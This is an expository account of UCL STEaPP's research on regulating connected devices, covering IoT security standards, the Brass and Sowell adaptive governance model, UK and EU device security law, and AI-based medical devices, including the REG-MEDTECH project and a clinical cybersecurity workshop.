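# UCL STEaPP's research on regulating connected devices, digital technology and AI

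## The department and its first studies of connected devices, 2016 to 2019

The Department of Science, Technology, Engineering and Public Policy (STEaPP) at University College London (UCL) teaches and researches how technical expertise can inform public policy. According to the department, it dates from 2013 and belongs to the university's Faculty of Engineering Sciences. Since 2016 a group of its researchers, Irina Brass prominent among them, has worked on how laws and technical standards can keep up with products that change after people have bought them. The group began with the security of internet-connected devices, went on to propose a general model of regulation, and from 2020 studied medical devices that contain AI. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funding body, paid for much of the early work through PETRAS, a research programme on the cybersecurity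 of connected devices.

Engineers call these devices the Internet of Things (IoT). They are physical objects, from cameras to insulin pumps, that sense, send or act on data over a network. They are hard to regulate because their safety can change after they are sold. An inspector can test an ordinary kettle once and expect it to behave much the same way in five years, but the safety of a connected camera depends on software that its maker may rewrite or abandon, on the other devices in the house, and on what attackers have learned since it was sold. A regulator's detailed description of a safe camera may therefore be out of date while the camera is still in use.

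Brass described a version of this difficulty to journalists in October 2016, as Hill and Davidson (2016) reported in *One-size-fits-all approach to internet of things regulation might be inappropriate*. The research organisation RAND had called for clear, standardised processes for governing personal data as a condition of linking IoT systems. Brass thought this was premature. Rules on electronic communications, competition, data protection, security and risk management already overlapped with each other and with rules for sectors such as healthcare, and she wanted a closer analysis of them first. She also pointed out that a sensor is a small, cheap part of a bigger system. More security can drain its battery or raise its price, but a weakness in it can expose much of what it connects to.

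A government that wants safer devices can pass a law, which is binding and enforced by a public authority, or rely on standards, which are voluntary. *Burden or benefit* (Blanchier, Down and colleagues, 2019) defines a formal standard as a document of voluntary rules for an agreed way of doing something, approved by a recognised body after the interested parties reach consensus. In the UK that body is the British Standards Institution (BSI), and its best-known international counterpart is ISO. A de facto standard lacks this approval. A company or industry alliance writes a specification that other firms adopt, and it generally reflects the interests and intellectual property of whoever wrote it. Firms use de facto standards partly because formal ones are slow to produce, taking BSI between one and four years and international bodies longer.

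Law and standards are hard to separate in practice. If a public hospital buys only devices that meet a certain standard, anyone who wants to sell to the hospital must meet it, even though the standard is formally optional.

### Why makers sold insecure devices

In the summer of 2017, Brass, Leonie Tanczer and colleagues set out the group's first full argument in *Regulating IoT*, a short article for a magazine on risk and regulation. Brass and Tanczer were postdoctoral researchers in the PETRAS team on standards, policy and governance, and their co-authors Madeline Carr and Jason Blackstock were among its principal investigators. Blackstock had come to UCL in 2013 to help set up STEaPP, according to XPRIZE's *Jason Blackstock*.

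They start from a market failure. Adequate security raises a manufacturer's costs and shortens a device's battery life, and the manufacturer has little economic reason to build it in. Their example is a pair of attacks in 2016. Attackers got into IoT devices around the world through easily guessable passwords set by the manufacturers, then used the devices to flood two internet infrastructure companies, OVH and Dyn, with traffic. These distributed denial-of-service attacks interrupted both companies' services for a time. They do not spell out the economics any further, but the damage in this example fell on OVH, Dyn and the people who relied on them, so neither the maker of a hijacked device nor its owner had much reason to care.

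Officials in the EU and the US had responded by promoting "security by design", the principle that manufacturers should build in protection from the start. Related principles followed, including "security by default" (the product arrives with its protections switched on) and "data protection by design and by default". Brass and colleagues saw several obstacles to putting these principles into practice. The relevant standards ranged from encryption inside a single device to risk management across a whole organisation, and the market had shown little sign of settling on a core set. Standards writers were working within individual sectors, although the devices were used across them. The principles were also not binding in either jurisdiction, so manufacturers could not be forced to follow them.

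They also expected the EU and the US to take different approaches. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, due to apply from 2018, would make data protection by design compulsory. But there were no guidelines yet on what that meant, so it was unclear whether the requirement would cover the security of a device as well as the handling of personal data. If it did not, the EU would need separate legislation for a certification scheme, which would take longer. They saw no sign of anything stricter in the US than the voluntary guidance issued by the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Homeland Security, which drew on frameworks from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They thought this split could slow the worldwide adoption of core standards.

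The researchers recommended that, in the meantime, the government coordinate as well as legislate. It could fund training in security and in data minimisation (collecting no more data than a service needs), and open it to small firms as well as government contractors. It could make it simpler for companies and public agencies to share information about threats. It could also reward firms that join information assurance schemes, which would give insurers better data for estimating cyber risk. The researchers added that Britain, on its way out of the EU, might have more room to try other regulatory designs.

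The paper's diagnosis is stronger than its proposed remedy. If makers leave security out because it earns them nothing, training courses don't change that. Of the measures listed, only the rewards and the insurance market address this incentive, and the paper contains no evidence on how large an effect either would have. It is a three-page argument with one worked example, and it reads best as a research agenda.

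### Too many standards, and little evidence of who follows them

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), then the UK ministry responsible for this area, commissioned PETRAS, a consortium of nine universities, to find out what others were already recommending on IoT security. Tanczer, Blythe and colleagues condensed two reviews from 2017 in *Summary literature review of industry recommendations and international developments on IoT security*. For one, they read public reports by 17 organisations, including Microsoft, Intel, Ericsson and the Internet Society. For the other, they read reports from 11 international forums, including the European Commission, the OECD and the World Economic Forum. They did not cover privacy.

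Industry bodies broadly wanted to regulate themselves, with open and voluntary standards. Independent security researchers, such as Bruce Schneier, often wanted binding rules. Companies disagreed about whether a security label on the box would help, since security is harder to measure than things like energy use, and it was unclear who would certify the products.

Despite the disagreement, Tanczer and colleagues found considerable agreement on what a decent device looks like. They tabulated every recommendation that came up at least twice: no default passwords, a way to report vulnerabilities, secure and routine software updates, and a statement of how long the maker will support the product. In October 2018 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) published a Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security with thirteen guidelines, which later fed into UK device security law.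 *Mapping of IoT Security Recommendations, Guidance and Standards* (DCMS, 2018) lists "No default passwords" as the first of these guidelines. The researchers were clearly close to the drafting of policy. It is harder to judge how much they changed it, because they were collecting advice that many others had already given.

Brass, Tanczer and colleagues (2018) gave the subject a more academic treatment in *Standardising a Moving Target*, which reviewed IoT security standards to see whether they were converging on a baseline, meaning a minimum that every connected device should meet. Through desk research, they gathered guidelines, codes of practice and technical specifications from public, private and non-profit bodies, concentrating on the UK, the EU and the US. They looked for what industry and government treated as default security across all sectors, and did not try to cover each sector's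 own standards, such as those for cars or medical devices. They also held a workshop in March 2017 on consumer goods, transport, health and utilities, and ran an online survey with BSI and IoTUK, a government-backed programme to promote the IoT.

The survey was small, with 26 respondents in the published chart. Their most common reason for using security standards was interoperability, getting devices from different makers to work together, at 22.9% of answers. Regulatory compliance followed at 18.3%, then certification and the requirements of public tenders at 14.5% each. With so few respondents the order means little, but firms do adopt security standards for reasons besides security.

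De facto standards dominated the field. Brass and colleagues traced them to a wide range of industry alliances, which agreed on some basics but competed on much else, and even ran parallel testing and certification schemes. The researchers saw the growing official interest in procurement rules and certification as a response to the market's slow self-regulation. They counted principles, guidelines and codes of practice as standards, along with technical specifications. That definition can include a trade association's advice leaflet, and industry bodies produce many of those. A narrower definition might have made the formal standards bodies look more important.

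A common baseline was hard to set because the applications vary so much and because the documents differed on what security meant. Some treated it as part of safety, others as part of consumer trust or of a system's integrity, so two documents could use the same word and call for different things.

The paper found limited information, for both government guidelines and industry schemes, about how many firms adopted the standards, how they implemented them and how often anyone reviewed them. Without that information, a regulator cannot tell whether a standard should be tightened, loosened or withdrawn. The adaptive model that Brass and others later proposed depends on this kind of feedback.

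Brass, Pothong and Hasham describe in *Navigating and Informing the IoT Standards Landscape* how BSI staff had trouble counting the formal standards relevant to the IoT. A first keyword search returned more than 400,000 standards. A search on one sector alone returned more than 50,000, from a database with entries from over 200 standards organisations. The team then built a grid of technology layers and industries and had sector experts check the keywords, which reduced the count to about 400 for a single industry. The large figures reflect bad indexing and duplicates more than the true number of standards, but a small company would start with the same kind of search. Industry-written standards were fewer and harder to classify, partly because the groups behind them formed and changed quickly.

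### Small firms and the standards body

By this time the researchers were working within the system they were studying. Irina Brass chaired BSI's technical committee on the Internet of Things (IoT/1) from 2017 to 2021, according to *Irina Brass*, her European University Institute profile. The profile also says that in 2020 she joined BSI's Standards Policy and Strategy Committee, which advises BSI's board on the preparation of British Standards. It lists her as Associate Professor in Regulation, Innovation and Public Policy at STEaPP. It is unclear whether she still sits on the policy committee. BSI's *Learn More About the Standards Policy and Strategy Committee (SPSC) Members* includes her, under an older job title, alongside a chair appointed in September 2025, but BSI's *Our People* names the same chair and does not list Brass.

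IoT/1 had concluded that small firms had too little say in formal standards-making. In July 2018 it held a workshop for these firms and for officials, retailers, consumer groups, trade associations and certification companies. Participants heard from DCMS and the committee, discussed their difficulties at a round table, and wrote up cases linking the products they were developing to business problems and gaps in standards. The 2019 guide by Brass and colleagues combines those discussions with comments from committee members and with PETRAS research.

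Its best material is on software updates. Domestic appliances last five to ten years, and most connected products outlive their security updates, but people keep using them for as long as the hardware works. Firms could tell buyers how long support will last, but a firm that prints an honest date on the box may lose sales to a rival that prints none, so disclosure works only if every firm has to do it. Workshop participants described a similar problem with interoperability. Customers want security cameras that connect to the big smart-home platforms, but a small camera maker can neither vouch for those platforms nor afford to build its own. Buyers also choose mostly on price, so a careful firm cannot easily recover its extra costs.

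Small firms at the workshop wanted three things from standards-makers:

- live repositories of known vulnerabilities and good practice, because formal standards take so long to write;
- ways to manage customers' identities securely, with integrated standards for testing security, safety and privacy, and a label or trust mark to show compliance;
- tiered risk assessment, with basic provisions for devices that share general features and further tiers according to sector, use or both.

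Their model for the last of these was the EU's REACH regulation on chemicals, which requires firms to collect and assess information on the hazards of their substances. They also asked for a regulatory framework for connected products, perhaps through an update of product safety and liability law. By contrast, Tanczer and colleagues had found a preference for self-regulation in reports from large companies and trade bodies. The reason for the difference may be economic, since a binding rule would stop a careful small firm from being undercut.

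The committee offered less than the firms had asked for. It planned to propose a new group within BSI's existing IoT community to share information about vulnerabilities, keep working towards standards that treat security, privacy and safety together, and "explore the possibility" of tiered risk standards.

Four master's students at STEaPP, supervised by Brass, did follow-up research on the guide through BSI's student research programme. Blanchier and colleagues surveyed 35 people, 16 of them from small IoT firms, and interviewed 12. They also went to industry events, where they met start-ups that did not know what a standard was. Of the 16 small firms, 11 used formal standards and 9 used industry-written ones, and 81% thought each kind beneficial. Yet seven of the 12 interviewees used no BSI or ISO standards. BSI staff helped with the survey, so it may well have reached people who already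 knew the organisation.

Eight of the 16 small firms picked cost as a barrier, more than picked any other. One interviewee complained that firms have to buy a standard before they can tell whether it is useful, and some standards refer to others that firms must also buy. Across all respondents, the most common complaints were not knowing which standards existed and not having the staff or time to deal with them.

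The students recommended free previews in plain English, real examples of standards saving companies money, and online tools and alerts so that small firms could comment on drafts without joining a committee. They also urged BSI to continue its pilot of "agile" standards, which committees would review more often and revise as the technology changed. Interviewees liked the idea, which is a fair reason to continue the pilot, but it remains unclear whether revising standards more often would improve them, or whether firms that lack the time to read one version could keep up with the revisions.

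The department's ties to BSI raise an obvious question of independence. Brass chaired the committee that called the workshop, co-wrote the resulting guide, and supervised the students who then advised BSI. BSI sells standards and certification, and the guide mentions its IoT Kitemark, a certification mark, as one way for firms to prove their products. Committee membership gave the researchers access to firms and officials that outsiders would have struggled to get. It may also have made more standards seem the natural solution, even though part of the problem was that there were already too many. The students did criticise BSI, however. They told it to separate its role as national standards body more clearly from its commercial business, because interviewees could not tell the two apart. They also disliked the name "agile", which meant different things to different people, and suggested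 that BSI consider "adaptive" instead.

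## A model of regulation that learns from security incidents, 2020 to 2021

The 2018 standards review had found many rules for connected devices but little information on whether the rules worked. Brass returned to that gap with Jesse Sowell, who had studied how engineers manage the internet's shared resources. *Adaptive governance for the Internet of Things* (Brass and Sowell, 2021) proposed a way for regulators to keep learning about devices after they reach people's homes. The article first appeared online in 2020.

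The model deals with two harms from insecure devices, one to consumers and one to the internet's infrastructure. Someone who breaks into a home camera can spy on the family, or use the camera to help flood other systems with traffic, as in the attacks of 2016. The family may not notice the second use, so a regulator that relies on customer complaints will miss most of these attacks, even if it hears about the spying. The engineers who filter hostile traffic for internet providers and security firms are better placed to see them.

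Brass and Sowell also distinguish well-known security risks from uncertainties that arise as more people use the devices and the system changes. A government can ban a known weakness, such as a shared default password, but it cannot list weaknesses that nobody has found yet. New rules had begun to address IoT security, but Brass and Sowell thought these rules lacked the feedback needed to keep up with emerging risks.

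Brass and Sowell propose connecting a central risk regulator to an epistemic community, political scientists' term for a network of experts with shared knowledge of a problem. Here the experts are the people who keep the internet secure day to day. They have current knowledge and their own ways of limiting damage, while the regulator has legal authority. Brass and Sowell want governments to plan a permanent channel through which the two can share knowledge. They emphasize this channel more than the usual argument over which instrument a regulator should choose.

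### Planning to change the rules

The model builds on earlier work on planned adaptive regulation, the subject of an international conference at STEaPP in January 2016. The conference report, *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), comes from the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a foundation based in Lausanne. The report applies the term to a policy only if policymakers, early in its design, commit to re-evaluating it periodically and perhaps revising it, and also set up a way to gather and synthesise new information for those re-evaluations.

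A rule that a minister rewrites after a scandal meets neither condition. Rules also seem to fail commonly by meeting only the first, when they have a review date but nobody collects evidence. Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University told the conference that research was often the weaker part of existing adaptive systems, even in US air quality regulation, the best-known example. Morgan also described a requirement that has remained in place without any review. Regulators once required extra metal in cast parts because of uncertainty about the casting process, and they still do, although engineers now understand casting well.

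Sowell examined the organisations behind such reviews in a chapter of Marchau, Walker and colleagues (2019), *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*. The chapter compares limits on fine particles in the air, Dutch flood defences, US aviation safety and the allocation of internet addresses. Sowell looked at what sets off a review, who weighs the evidence, and how independent they are of the rule-makers.

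Some reviews follow a fixed schedule, such as the Dutch review of flood protection standards every 12 years. Aviation safety depends on unpredictable events, so the US pays investigators to be ready for them. The National Transportation Safety Board sends a team to every civil aviation accident and makes recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration, which writes the safety rules. The board also keeps a database of incidents, looks for patterns across them, and studies near misses.

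The network engineers who help set the rules for internet addresses are the closest example of the experts in Brass and Sowell's model. Five regional non-profit registries allocate these addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet, and the engineers largely write the allocation rules. An engineer who finds that a rule does not match practice can propose a change. Objections count only if they come with reasons, and a proposal often needs the support of more than 70% of credible contributors. In most regions the registry's board then checks that the engineers followed the procedure.

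The analogy with connected devices is imperfect. Engineers who write a bad rule on addresses are affected by it themselves, so they have a reason to be careful. Network operators are harmed by insecure cameras, but camera makers and their customers would pay for stricter rules. That is a good reason to let operators advise but leave the decision to a public regulator.

### From a flaw to a new rule

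Brass and Sowell's channel and Sowell's account of reviews together form a loop. The five steps below are reconstructed from the two works, and the ways each can fail are partly inferred.

1. Network operators, security researchers or incident response teams detect a flaw or an attack. They will miss it if nobody monitors that type of device or if the hostile traffic looks ordinary.
2. They tell the regulator what kind of weakness it is, how many devices have it, what damage it has done and how they have contained it. They may keep quiet if a client wants secrecy, if they fear a lawsuit, or if earlier reports led to nothing.
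3. Specialists assess whether one company made a mistake or the rules have a gap. This takes staff with the right skills, and without them the reports pile up.
4. The regulator decides whether to act. The experts can estimate the risk, but somebody accountable to the public has to weigh it against higher prices or the loss of small firms. Lobbying can stop a sound recommendation at this point.
5. The regulator amends a rule, or a standards body amends a technical standard, and firms get a date for complying. The experts then watch whether the problem shrinks. If the amendment takes three years, attackers may have moved on.

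A hypothetical home camera complies with a national ban on shared default passwords because every buyer sets a unique password. But the manufacturer has left a maintenance login in the software, with the same secret key in every unit. An internet provider notices odd bursts of traffic from thousands of homes and exchanges information with other providers. A researcher traces the traffic to the camera and finds the key. The providers block the traffic and the manufacturer sends out a software update.

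Ordinary security work would usually end after the one camera was repaired, leaving the rule unchanged. In the adaptive model, the providers and the researcher also send their findings to the regulator. Its specialists discover that four other manufacturers bought the same software from the same supplier, and that the ban covers passwords chosen for users but not hidden maintenance keys. The regulator consults, extends the ban to all shared keys, and gives firms a year to comply. A year after that, the providers report whether they still see attacks of this type.

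The example also shows how much depends on the third step. If the specialists had treated the camera as one firm's mistake, the regulator might have fined the firm and left the gap open for the other four.

### How anticipatory regulation differs

In the same period, the innovation foundation Nesta was encouraging British regulators to take a different approach. Nesta's *A working model for anticipatory regulation* describes advisory, adaptive and anticipatory modes of regulation. In the advisory mode, a regulator helps a firm fit a new product to existing rules, often relaxing them temporarily so that the firm can test it. In the adaptive mode, the regulator may also change the rules, generally case by case, if a trial shows that they block something useful. Nesta's example is the "sandbox" of the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, where firms try out new services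 under safeguards.

The anticipatory mode starts earlier, perhaps before a technology is ready for use. Regulators look for future risks and opportunities, run trials with companies and local authorities, involve the public, and work towards a shared vision of the next 10 to 20 years. At this stage they are more likely to issue guidelines than binding rules. The UK government has since set up a body with some of these tasks, the Regulatory Horizons Council. OECD's *Turning Anticipatory Regulation from Principle to Practice* describes it as an independent expert committee that advises ministers on the rules new technologies will need.

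Nesta uses the word "adaptive" differently from Brass and Sowell. In Nesta's scheme, regulators usually adapt because an innovator wants to bring a product to market, whereas for Brass and Sowell they adapt in response to evidence of risk from products already in use, and the resulting change may well make life harder for innovators. Anticipatory regulators can also act before anyone gets hurt, while those that learn from incidents mostly have to wait for one. But forecasts are often wrong, and an incident shows that the problem is real.

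The two approaches can work together. *Regulation fit for complexity*, from the international engineering safety programme Engineering X, says that adaptive regulation needs better anticipation. It also suggests combining a central authority's oversight with the know-how and speed of independent self-regulation, which is close to Brass and Sowell's design. Neither approach had much evidence behind it. In 2019, Nesta's *Renewing Regulation* acknowledged that there was little robust evidence on the impact of different regulatory practices, and recommended spending at least a tenth of any government fund in this area on support and evaluation.

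Brass has also applied adaptive regulation to medicines. According to EUI, she leads a project on adaptive regulatory strategies for advanced biotherapeutics (complex treatments made from biological material) within the publicly funded Future Targeted Healthcare Manufacturing Hub. Medicines regulators have long had to approve products before knowing everything about them. At the 2016 conference, Hans-Georg Eichler of the European Medicines Agency argued for authorising therapies gradually. An agency could first approve a therapy for the patients with the greatest unmet need, collect data on them, and widen access later. Eichler also warned that withdrawing a product can be difficult or impossible if the promised follow-up studies are never delivered.

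*The UK's emerging regulatory framework for point-of-care manufacture* explains that the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK, proposed a framework for making such therapies in or near hospitals because it expected this new practice to grow. Preparing in this way is closer to Nesta's anticipatory mode.

In 2014 the UK opened a single advice service for developers of regenerative medicine, staffed by several regulators. *Biomodifying the 'natural'* describes this as a possible case of adaptive regulation, but one that dealt only with a narrow group of people concerned with the product. The same criticism would apply to Brass and Sowell's channel for connected devices if only security engineers used it. Engineers can count hijacked cameras, but they are no better placed than anyone else to judge how much intrusion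 a household should have to tolerate. Nesta's approach is stronger on this point because it emphasises public involvement.

### The case for voluntary governance, and three objections

Some American writers agree that network experts know most about IoT security, and conclude that governments should leave more of it to them. *The Resilience Approach to Cybersecurity Policy in the Internet of Things Ecosystem* (2020), published by the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University, makes this case in detail. It argues that uniform central rules tend to lag behind the devices, and recommends policies that keep the system able to adapt, through several overlapping centres of decision-making, cooperation between peers, and "soft law" such as guidelines and voluntary codes.

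In *Markets, not mandates, will secure the internet of things*, the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, likewise argues that security standards should develop spontaneously before any official intervention. Techdirt's *Using Networks To Govern Network Problems* applies the idea to botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices used to send floods of traffic. It says policymakers should help many decision-making centres to emerge.

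Voluntary governance by operators has strong advantages in emergencies, because operators can block an attack within hours, faster than any regulator could. Several independent groups trying different defences may also find a good one sooner than a single ministry would. But operators cannot make a manufacturer build a better camera, and the market failure that Brass and Tanczer described in 2017 gives manufacturers little reason to do so unprompted. The devices involved in the 2016 attacks were left to voluntary governance, and operators had to deal with the traffic. Brass and Sowell's combination in theory works better, because experts remain free to respond while the regulator can change what firms may sell.

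One problem with adaptive regulation is legal uncertainty. A company that designs a camera this year wants to know which rules will apply when the camera goes on sale. Kenneth Oye of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told the 2016 conference that firms like predictability and suspect that revisions will only make rules stricter. IRGC replies that some instability is unavoidable when the technology keeps changing. A fixed rule becomes more outdated until a crisis forces an abrupt overhaul, so scheduled reviews may give investors more warning. This argument works well for reviews on fixed dates but less well for reviews that follow incidents, since nobody knows when the next incident will come. Fixed notice periods would help, as would a willingness to drop requirements that no longer do anything.

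Industry could also capture the process. Many of the people who understand device security work for companies with a stake in the rules, and a permanent channel to the regulator would give them regular access. The best reply to this concern comes from aviation, where accident investigators once sat inside the US Department of Transportation. After officials resisted their recommendations, Congress made their board independent. As Sowell explains in Marchau and colleagues, Federal Aviation Administration staff still help with some investigations but take no part in deciding the probable cause. A device regulator could take evidence from company engineers but keep them out of the assessment. That would reduce the risk of capture but not remove it, because someone would still have to find independent assessors in a field where industry pays well.

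The last objection is cost. A regulator has to pay skilled people to respond to events that may never happen, and a finance ministry will see that as an easy cut. A plausible reply is that operators and researchers already do most of the detection, so the state needs to pay only for the channel and the assessment. That would be much cheaper than building a national monitoring service from nothing, but it assumes that private experts will keep supplying evidence at their own expense, and they may not if they see no results. It is also unclear how many staff a working loop would need. The comparison with aviation may understate the workload, since the US investigates a modest number of crashes while new software flaws turn up every day.

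### How much of the loop is in UK and EU law

The UK's 2018 Code of Practice for connected devices included the first part of the loop. It asked firms to publish a contact for people who find security flaws and to act on their reports in good time. But the code was voluntary, and the reports were to go mainly to the manufacturer, so a public authority would not necessarily hear about them.

Some of this became compulsory in April 2024 under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022. TechTarget's *Explore the relationship between IoT governance and privacy* lists duties to meet password requirements, give information about minimum periods of security updates, and supply a statement of compliance with the product. Manufacturers must also publish a way to report flaws, acknowledge reports, and keep the sender informed until they resolve the problem.

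The maker of the hypothetical camera would therefore have to answer the researcher who found the hidden key. It would have to tell buyers how long updates will last, but the law sets no minimum period. It would have to notify the authorities if it broke one of the security requirements, but a newly found flaw is not in itself a breach, so the regulator might never learn about the key or about the four other firms with the same software. Ministers can amend the security requirements through regulations, without a new Act, so the UK regime has a version of the model's first step and the legal means for its last, but little to connect them.

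The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further. A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go through a single platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set these duties to start on 11 September 2026 and most of its other requirements to start on 11 December 2027. On that timetable, the reporting system has been running for less than three months, so it is too early to judge how well it works.

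Every two years, ENISA must also use the notifications to write a report on emerging risks, and the European Commission must review the Act by December 2030 and every four years after that. These provisions nearly meet IRGC's two conditions: a commitment to re-evaluate and a planned supply of evidence.

Two differences from Brass and Sowell's model remain. First, the compulsory reports come from manufacturers, who have reasons to play down a flaw and may be the last to notice one. Network operators and researchers can report to the same authorities, but only voluntarily. Second, manufacturers must report a flaw only if attackers are already exploiting it, so a serious weakness that a researcher finds first, the equivalent of an aviation near miss, can stay out of the official evidence.

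Changing the rules may be slow as well. Standards bodies can revise the technical standards that firms use to show compliance, and the Commission can update the lists of products that need stricter checks. But the essential security requirements are part of the Act itself, so amending them would take new legislation. If the camera's hidden key exposed a gap in a technical standard, the EU could close it fairly quickly, but a gap in the essential requirements could stay open for years.

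The UK and EU laws both came after Brass and Sowell's article, but their resemblance to it is weak evidence that it influenced them. The 2018 code already included reporting flaws to manufacturers, which security researchers had done for many years before that.

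## AI in medical devices, 2020 to 2024

Medical device law depends heavily on a product's stated purpose. A manufacturer states what the product is for and who should use it, shows that it does this job safely, and then sells the product it tested. This approach suits a hip implant, whose design does not change after surgery.

It suits connected, intelligent medical devices less well. Brass and colleagues use this term for a medical device, or software that counts as one, that is networked, uses AI, or both. Like a connected camera, such a device can become riskier after approval because of an update or a newly found flaw. If it uses machine learning, its model may also be adaptive, meaning that it keeps changing as it handles new data. Even a locked model, which stays the same until the manufacturer replaces it, can perform worse if a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to treat patients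 unlike those in the training data.

STEaPP's work on these devices began with a student project for BSI in 2020. According to BSI's *Regulatory and Standardization Challenges for Connected and Intelligent Medical Devices*, the students planned interviews, a survey and industry meetings on how global standards could help secure the devices across the supply chain. Their initial hypothesis was that standards might offer stability while new technology disrupted the regulations. The department's earlier research gave some reason to doubt this, since it had found that standards for connected devices were numerous and slow to change.

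### A heart monitor, from approval to a missed diagnosis

A hypothetical heart monitor shows where the difficulties arise. A company sells a patch that records a patient's heart rhythm at home and sends the recording to a server, where machine-learning software looks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that makes a stroke more likely.

The company first has to work out the risk class. Great Britain still uses rules derived from older EU law, which put most devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III in rising order of risk. Northern Ireland follows newer EU rules. The class depends largely on the purpose the company states. Software that monitors for dangerous rhythms belongs in a higher class than software that only sorts recordings for a technician to read. If the company sells the patch as a fitness tracker with no medical purpose, device law may not apply.

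For most Class I products, the manufacturer declares that the product meets the requirements and registers it with the MHRA. For higher classes, an independent organisation called an approved body checks the evidence first. Suppose the patch is in Class IIa, and the company shows its approved body a trial in which the software found 95% of cases among older patients at two hospitals.

A year later, the company retrains the software on recordings from 20 more hospitals. The new version finds more cases overall but misses more in younger women. The company must judge whether the change is significant enough to take back to the approved body. Doing so would make patients wait for a version that is better for most of them, but otherwise nobody outside the company would look at it before it reaches them. Meanwhile, a security researcher discovers that an attacker could alter recordings on their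 way to the server, which makes the device riskier than the approved body believed, even though the company has changed nothing.

Then a woman of 40 has a stroke after wearing the patch for two weeks without an alert. Her doctors treat the stroke but have no particular reason to suspect the patch, because a missed rhythm produces no error message. Unless somebody makes the connection and reports it, neither the company nor the MHRA will learn that the device may have failed. If they do, they will also need to know which version of the software was running at the time.

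### REG-MEDTECH and its white paper

From October 2021 to March 2023, Brass and Andrew Mkwashi, a research fellow at STEaPP, studied these problems in the REG-MEDTECH project. PETRAS funded it, and BSI and the MHRA were partners. PETRAS's *REG-MEDTECH*, a summary sheet, lists cybersecurity, the integrity of AI systems, and data governance as areas of interest.

The researchers reviewed the literature and relevant standards, including those still in development. They interviewed 14 people, then held a roundtable with BSI and the MHRA on 27 April 2022. The sheet lists 45 roundtable participants, but its rows add up to 46, which with the 14 interviewees matches its overall total of 60.

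Of those 60, 16 came from health facilities and only three from device manufacturers. The sheet lists no manufacturers among the interviewees, but UCL's announcement of the results quotes an interview with one, so the categories may not be exact. Either way, the project heard much more from the people who use, assess and study these devices than from the firms that make them. A sample like this is good for finding problems, but it can't establish which are most common or do the most harm.

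The project also produced a free tool that maps existing and forthcoming standards for these devices, because BSI's own staff had once had trouble finding the standards relevant to connected products. The tool will stay useful only if someone updates it as committees publish new documents.

The main result was a 2022 white paper, *The Future of Medical Device Regulation and Standards*. UCL's announcement (2022) sets out seven challenges, most of which would affect the heart monitor.

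The first issue is liability, because these devices are complex, they change through updates and learning, and several parties share responsibility for them. The company that sells the patch may have bought the algorithm from a software developer, and a nurse may have attached the patch badly. If a patient is harmed, it could be hard to establish whose mistake caused it, and each party has a reason to blame the others.

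Devices are hard to classify by risk because an attack, or the limited predictability of machine learning, can change the characteristics that determine their class. The white paper also raises the problem of detecting and managing security flaws, especially in devices whose makers have no clear policy on reporting flaws, maintenance and updates. Manufacturers of consumer devices had neglected the same things, but a flaw in a heart monitor can do more harm than one in most household products.

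New devices also have to work with older parts of a hospital's computer systems, which can impair the devices' performance or expose them to attack. The maker of the patch can secure its own server and still have to send results to a hospital computer that no longer gets updates. IMDRF (2023), an international forum of medical device regulators, has since addressed part of this problem by offering manufacturers and hospitals ways to identify older devices and keep them secure. It presents these as options that each country can fit into its own system.

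The next difficulty is explaining what an AI device does. According to PETRAS's project summary, regulators may want the software to be transparent, but manufacturers lack specifications for how to achieve this in practice or prove that they have done so. If a rule requires only "explainability", the heart monitor company could publish the software's error rates, highlight the part of a recording that led to an alert, or do both, but it wouldn't know whether an approved body would accept the result.

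Bias can enter through the training data or the learning process. One manufacturer at the roundtable said that access to diverse clinical data was essential to an algorithm's integrity, but that standards did not cover it. The manufacturer worried about overfitting, in which software learns the peculiarities of its training data and does badly on other patients. The hypothetical patch had a related weakness from the start, because the company had tested it only on older people at two hospitals.

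The last challenge is managing data over the life of the device, from input data to results. UCL reports that the researchers want controls on the quality and integrity of data for software and AI devices, and that standards and regulatory guidelines largely lacked these controls.

The white paper makes recommendations to standards bodies, regulators and international organisations, and its authors want the seven challenges to inform future standards and guidelines. They thought regulatory frameworks were already emerging, but organisations lacked the detailed standards and guidance needed to comply with them. Rob Turpin, BSI's head of healthcare standards, went on a podcast, The Standards Show, to discuss how the findings would be used.

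Standards are a sensible remedy for some of these problems. A committee can specify how to document training data or how quickly to respond to a reported flaw, but courts and legislators have to decide who pays compensation when a patient is harmed. The first finding on the project's list is that standards-making is too slow for the pace of innovation. More standards will help only if committees can write and revise them faster, and the project offers little evidence on how to bring that about. One manufacturer the researchers interviewed doubted that a single set of rules could work at all, given how many uses of AI and how many authorities are involved.

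### Clinicians faced with failing devices

The project also concluded that standards and regulations should draw more on the experience of the clinicians who use these devices. This conclusion appears in *Emerging Digital Technologies in Patient Care*, the report of a workshop that the team and BSI held in London on 23 February 2023. The adaptive model that Brass and Sowell had proposed for connected devices relied on network engineers to notice attacks, but in a hospital doctors and nurses would have to do much of this work.

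*Insights From a Clinically Orientated Workshop on Health Care Cybersecurity* (Straw, Brass and colleagues, 2024) analyses the workshop's discussions and exercises. Isabel Straw was a doctor and a PhD candidate at UCL. The 52 participants came from the UK, the EU and the US, and included 20 clinicians, 14 academics and six people from device manufacturers and developers. They listened to talks, held a general discussion, and then split into groups to work through six fictional scenarios based on published cases. Five scribes took notes, and the researchers used thematic analysis, coding the notes to identify themes.

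One scenario was set in an intensive care unit. Ventilators that could update their own settings malfunctioned, patients went into cardiac arrest, and the staff could not interpret the settings. The group first thought of disconnecting everyone from the machines, although these patients needed help to breathe. They recalled an epidemic in Copenhagen in 1952, when medical students ventilated patients by hand. Participants said they had never had any training on such an event.

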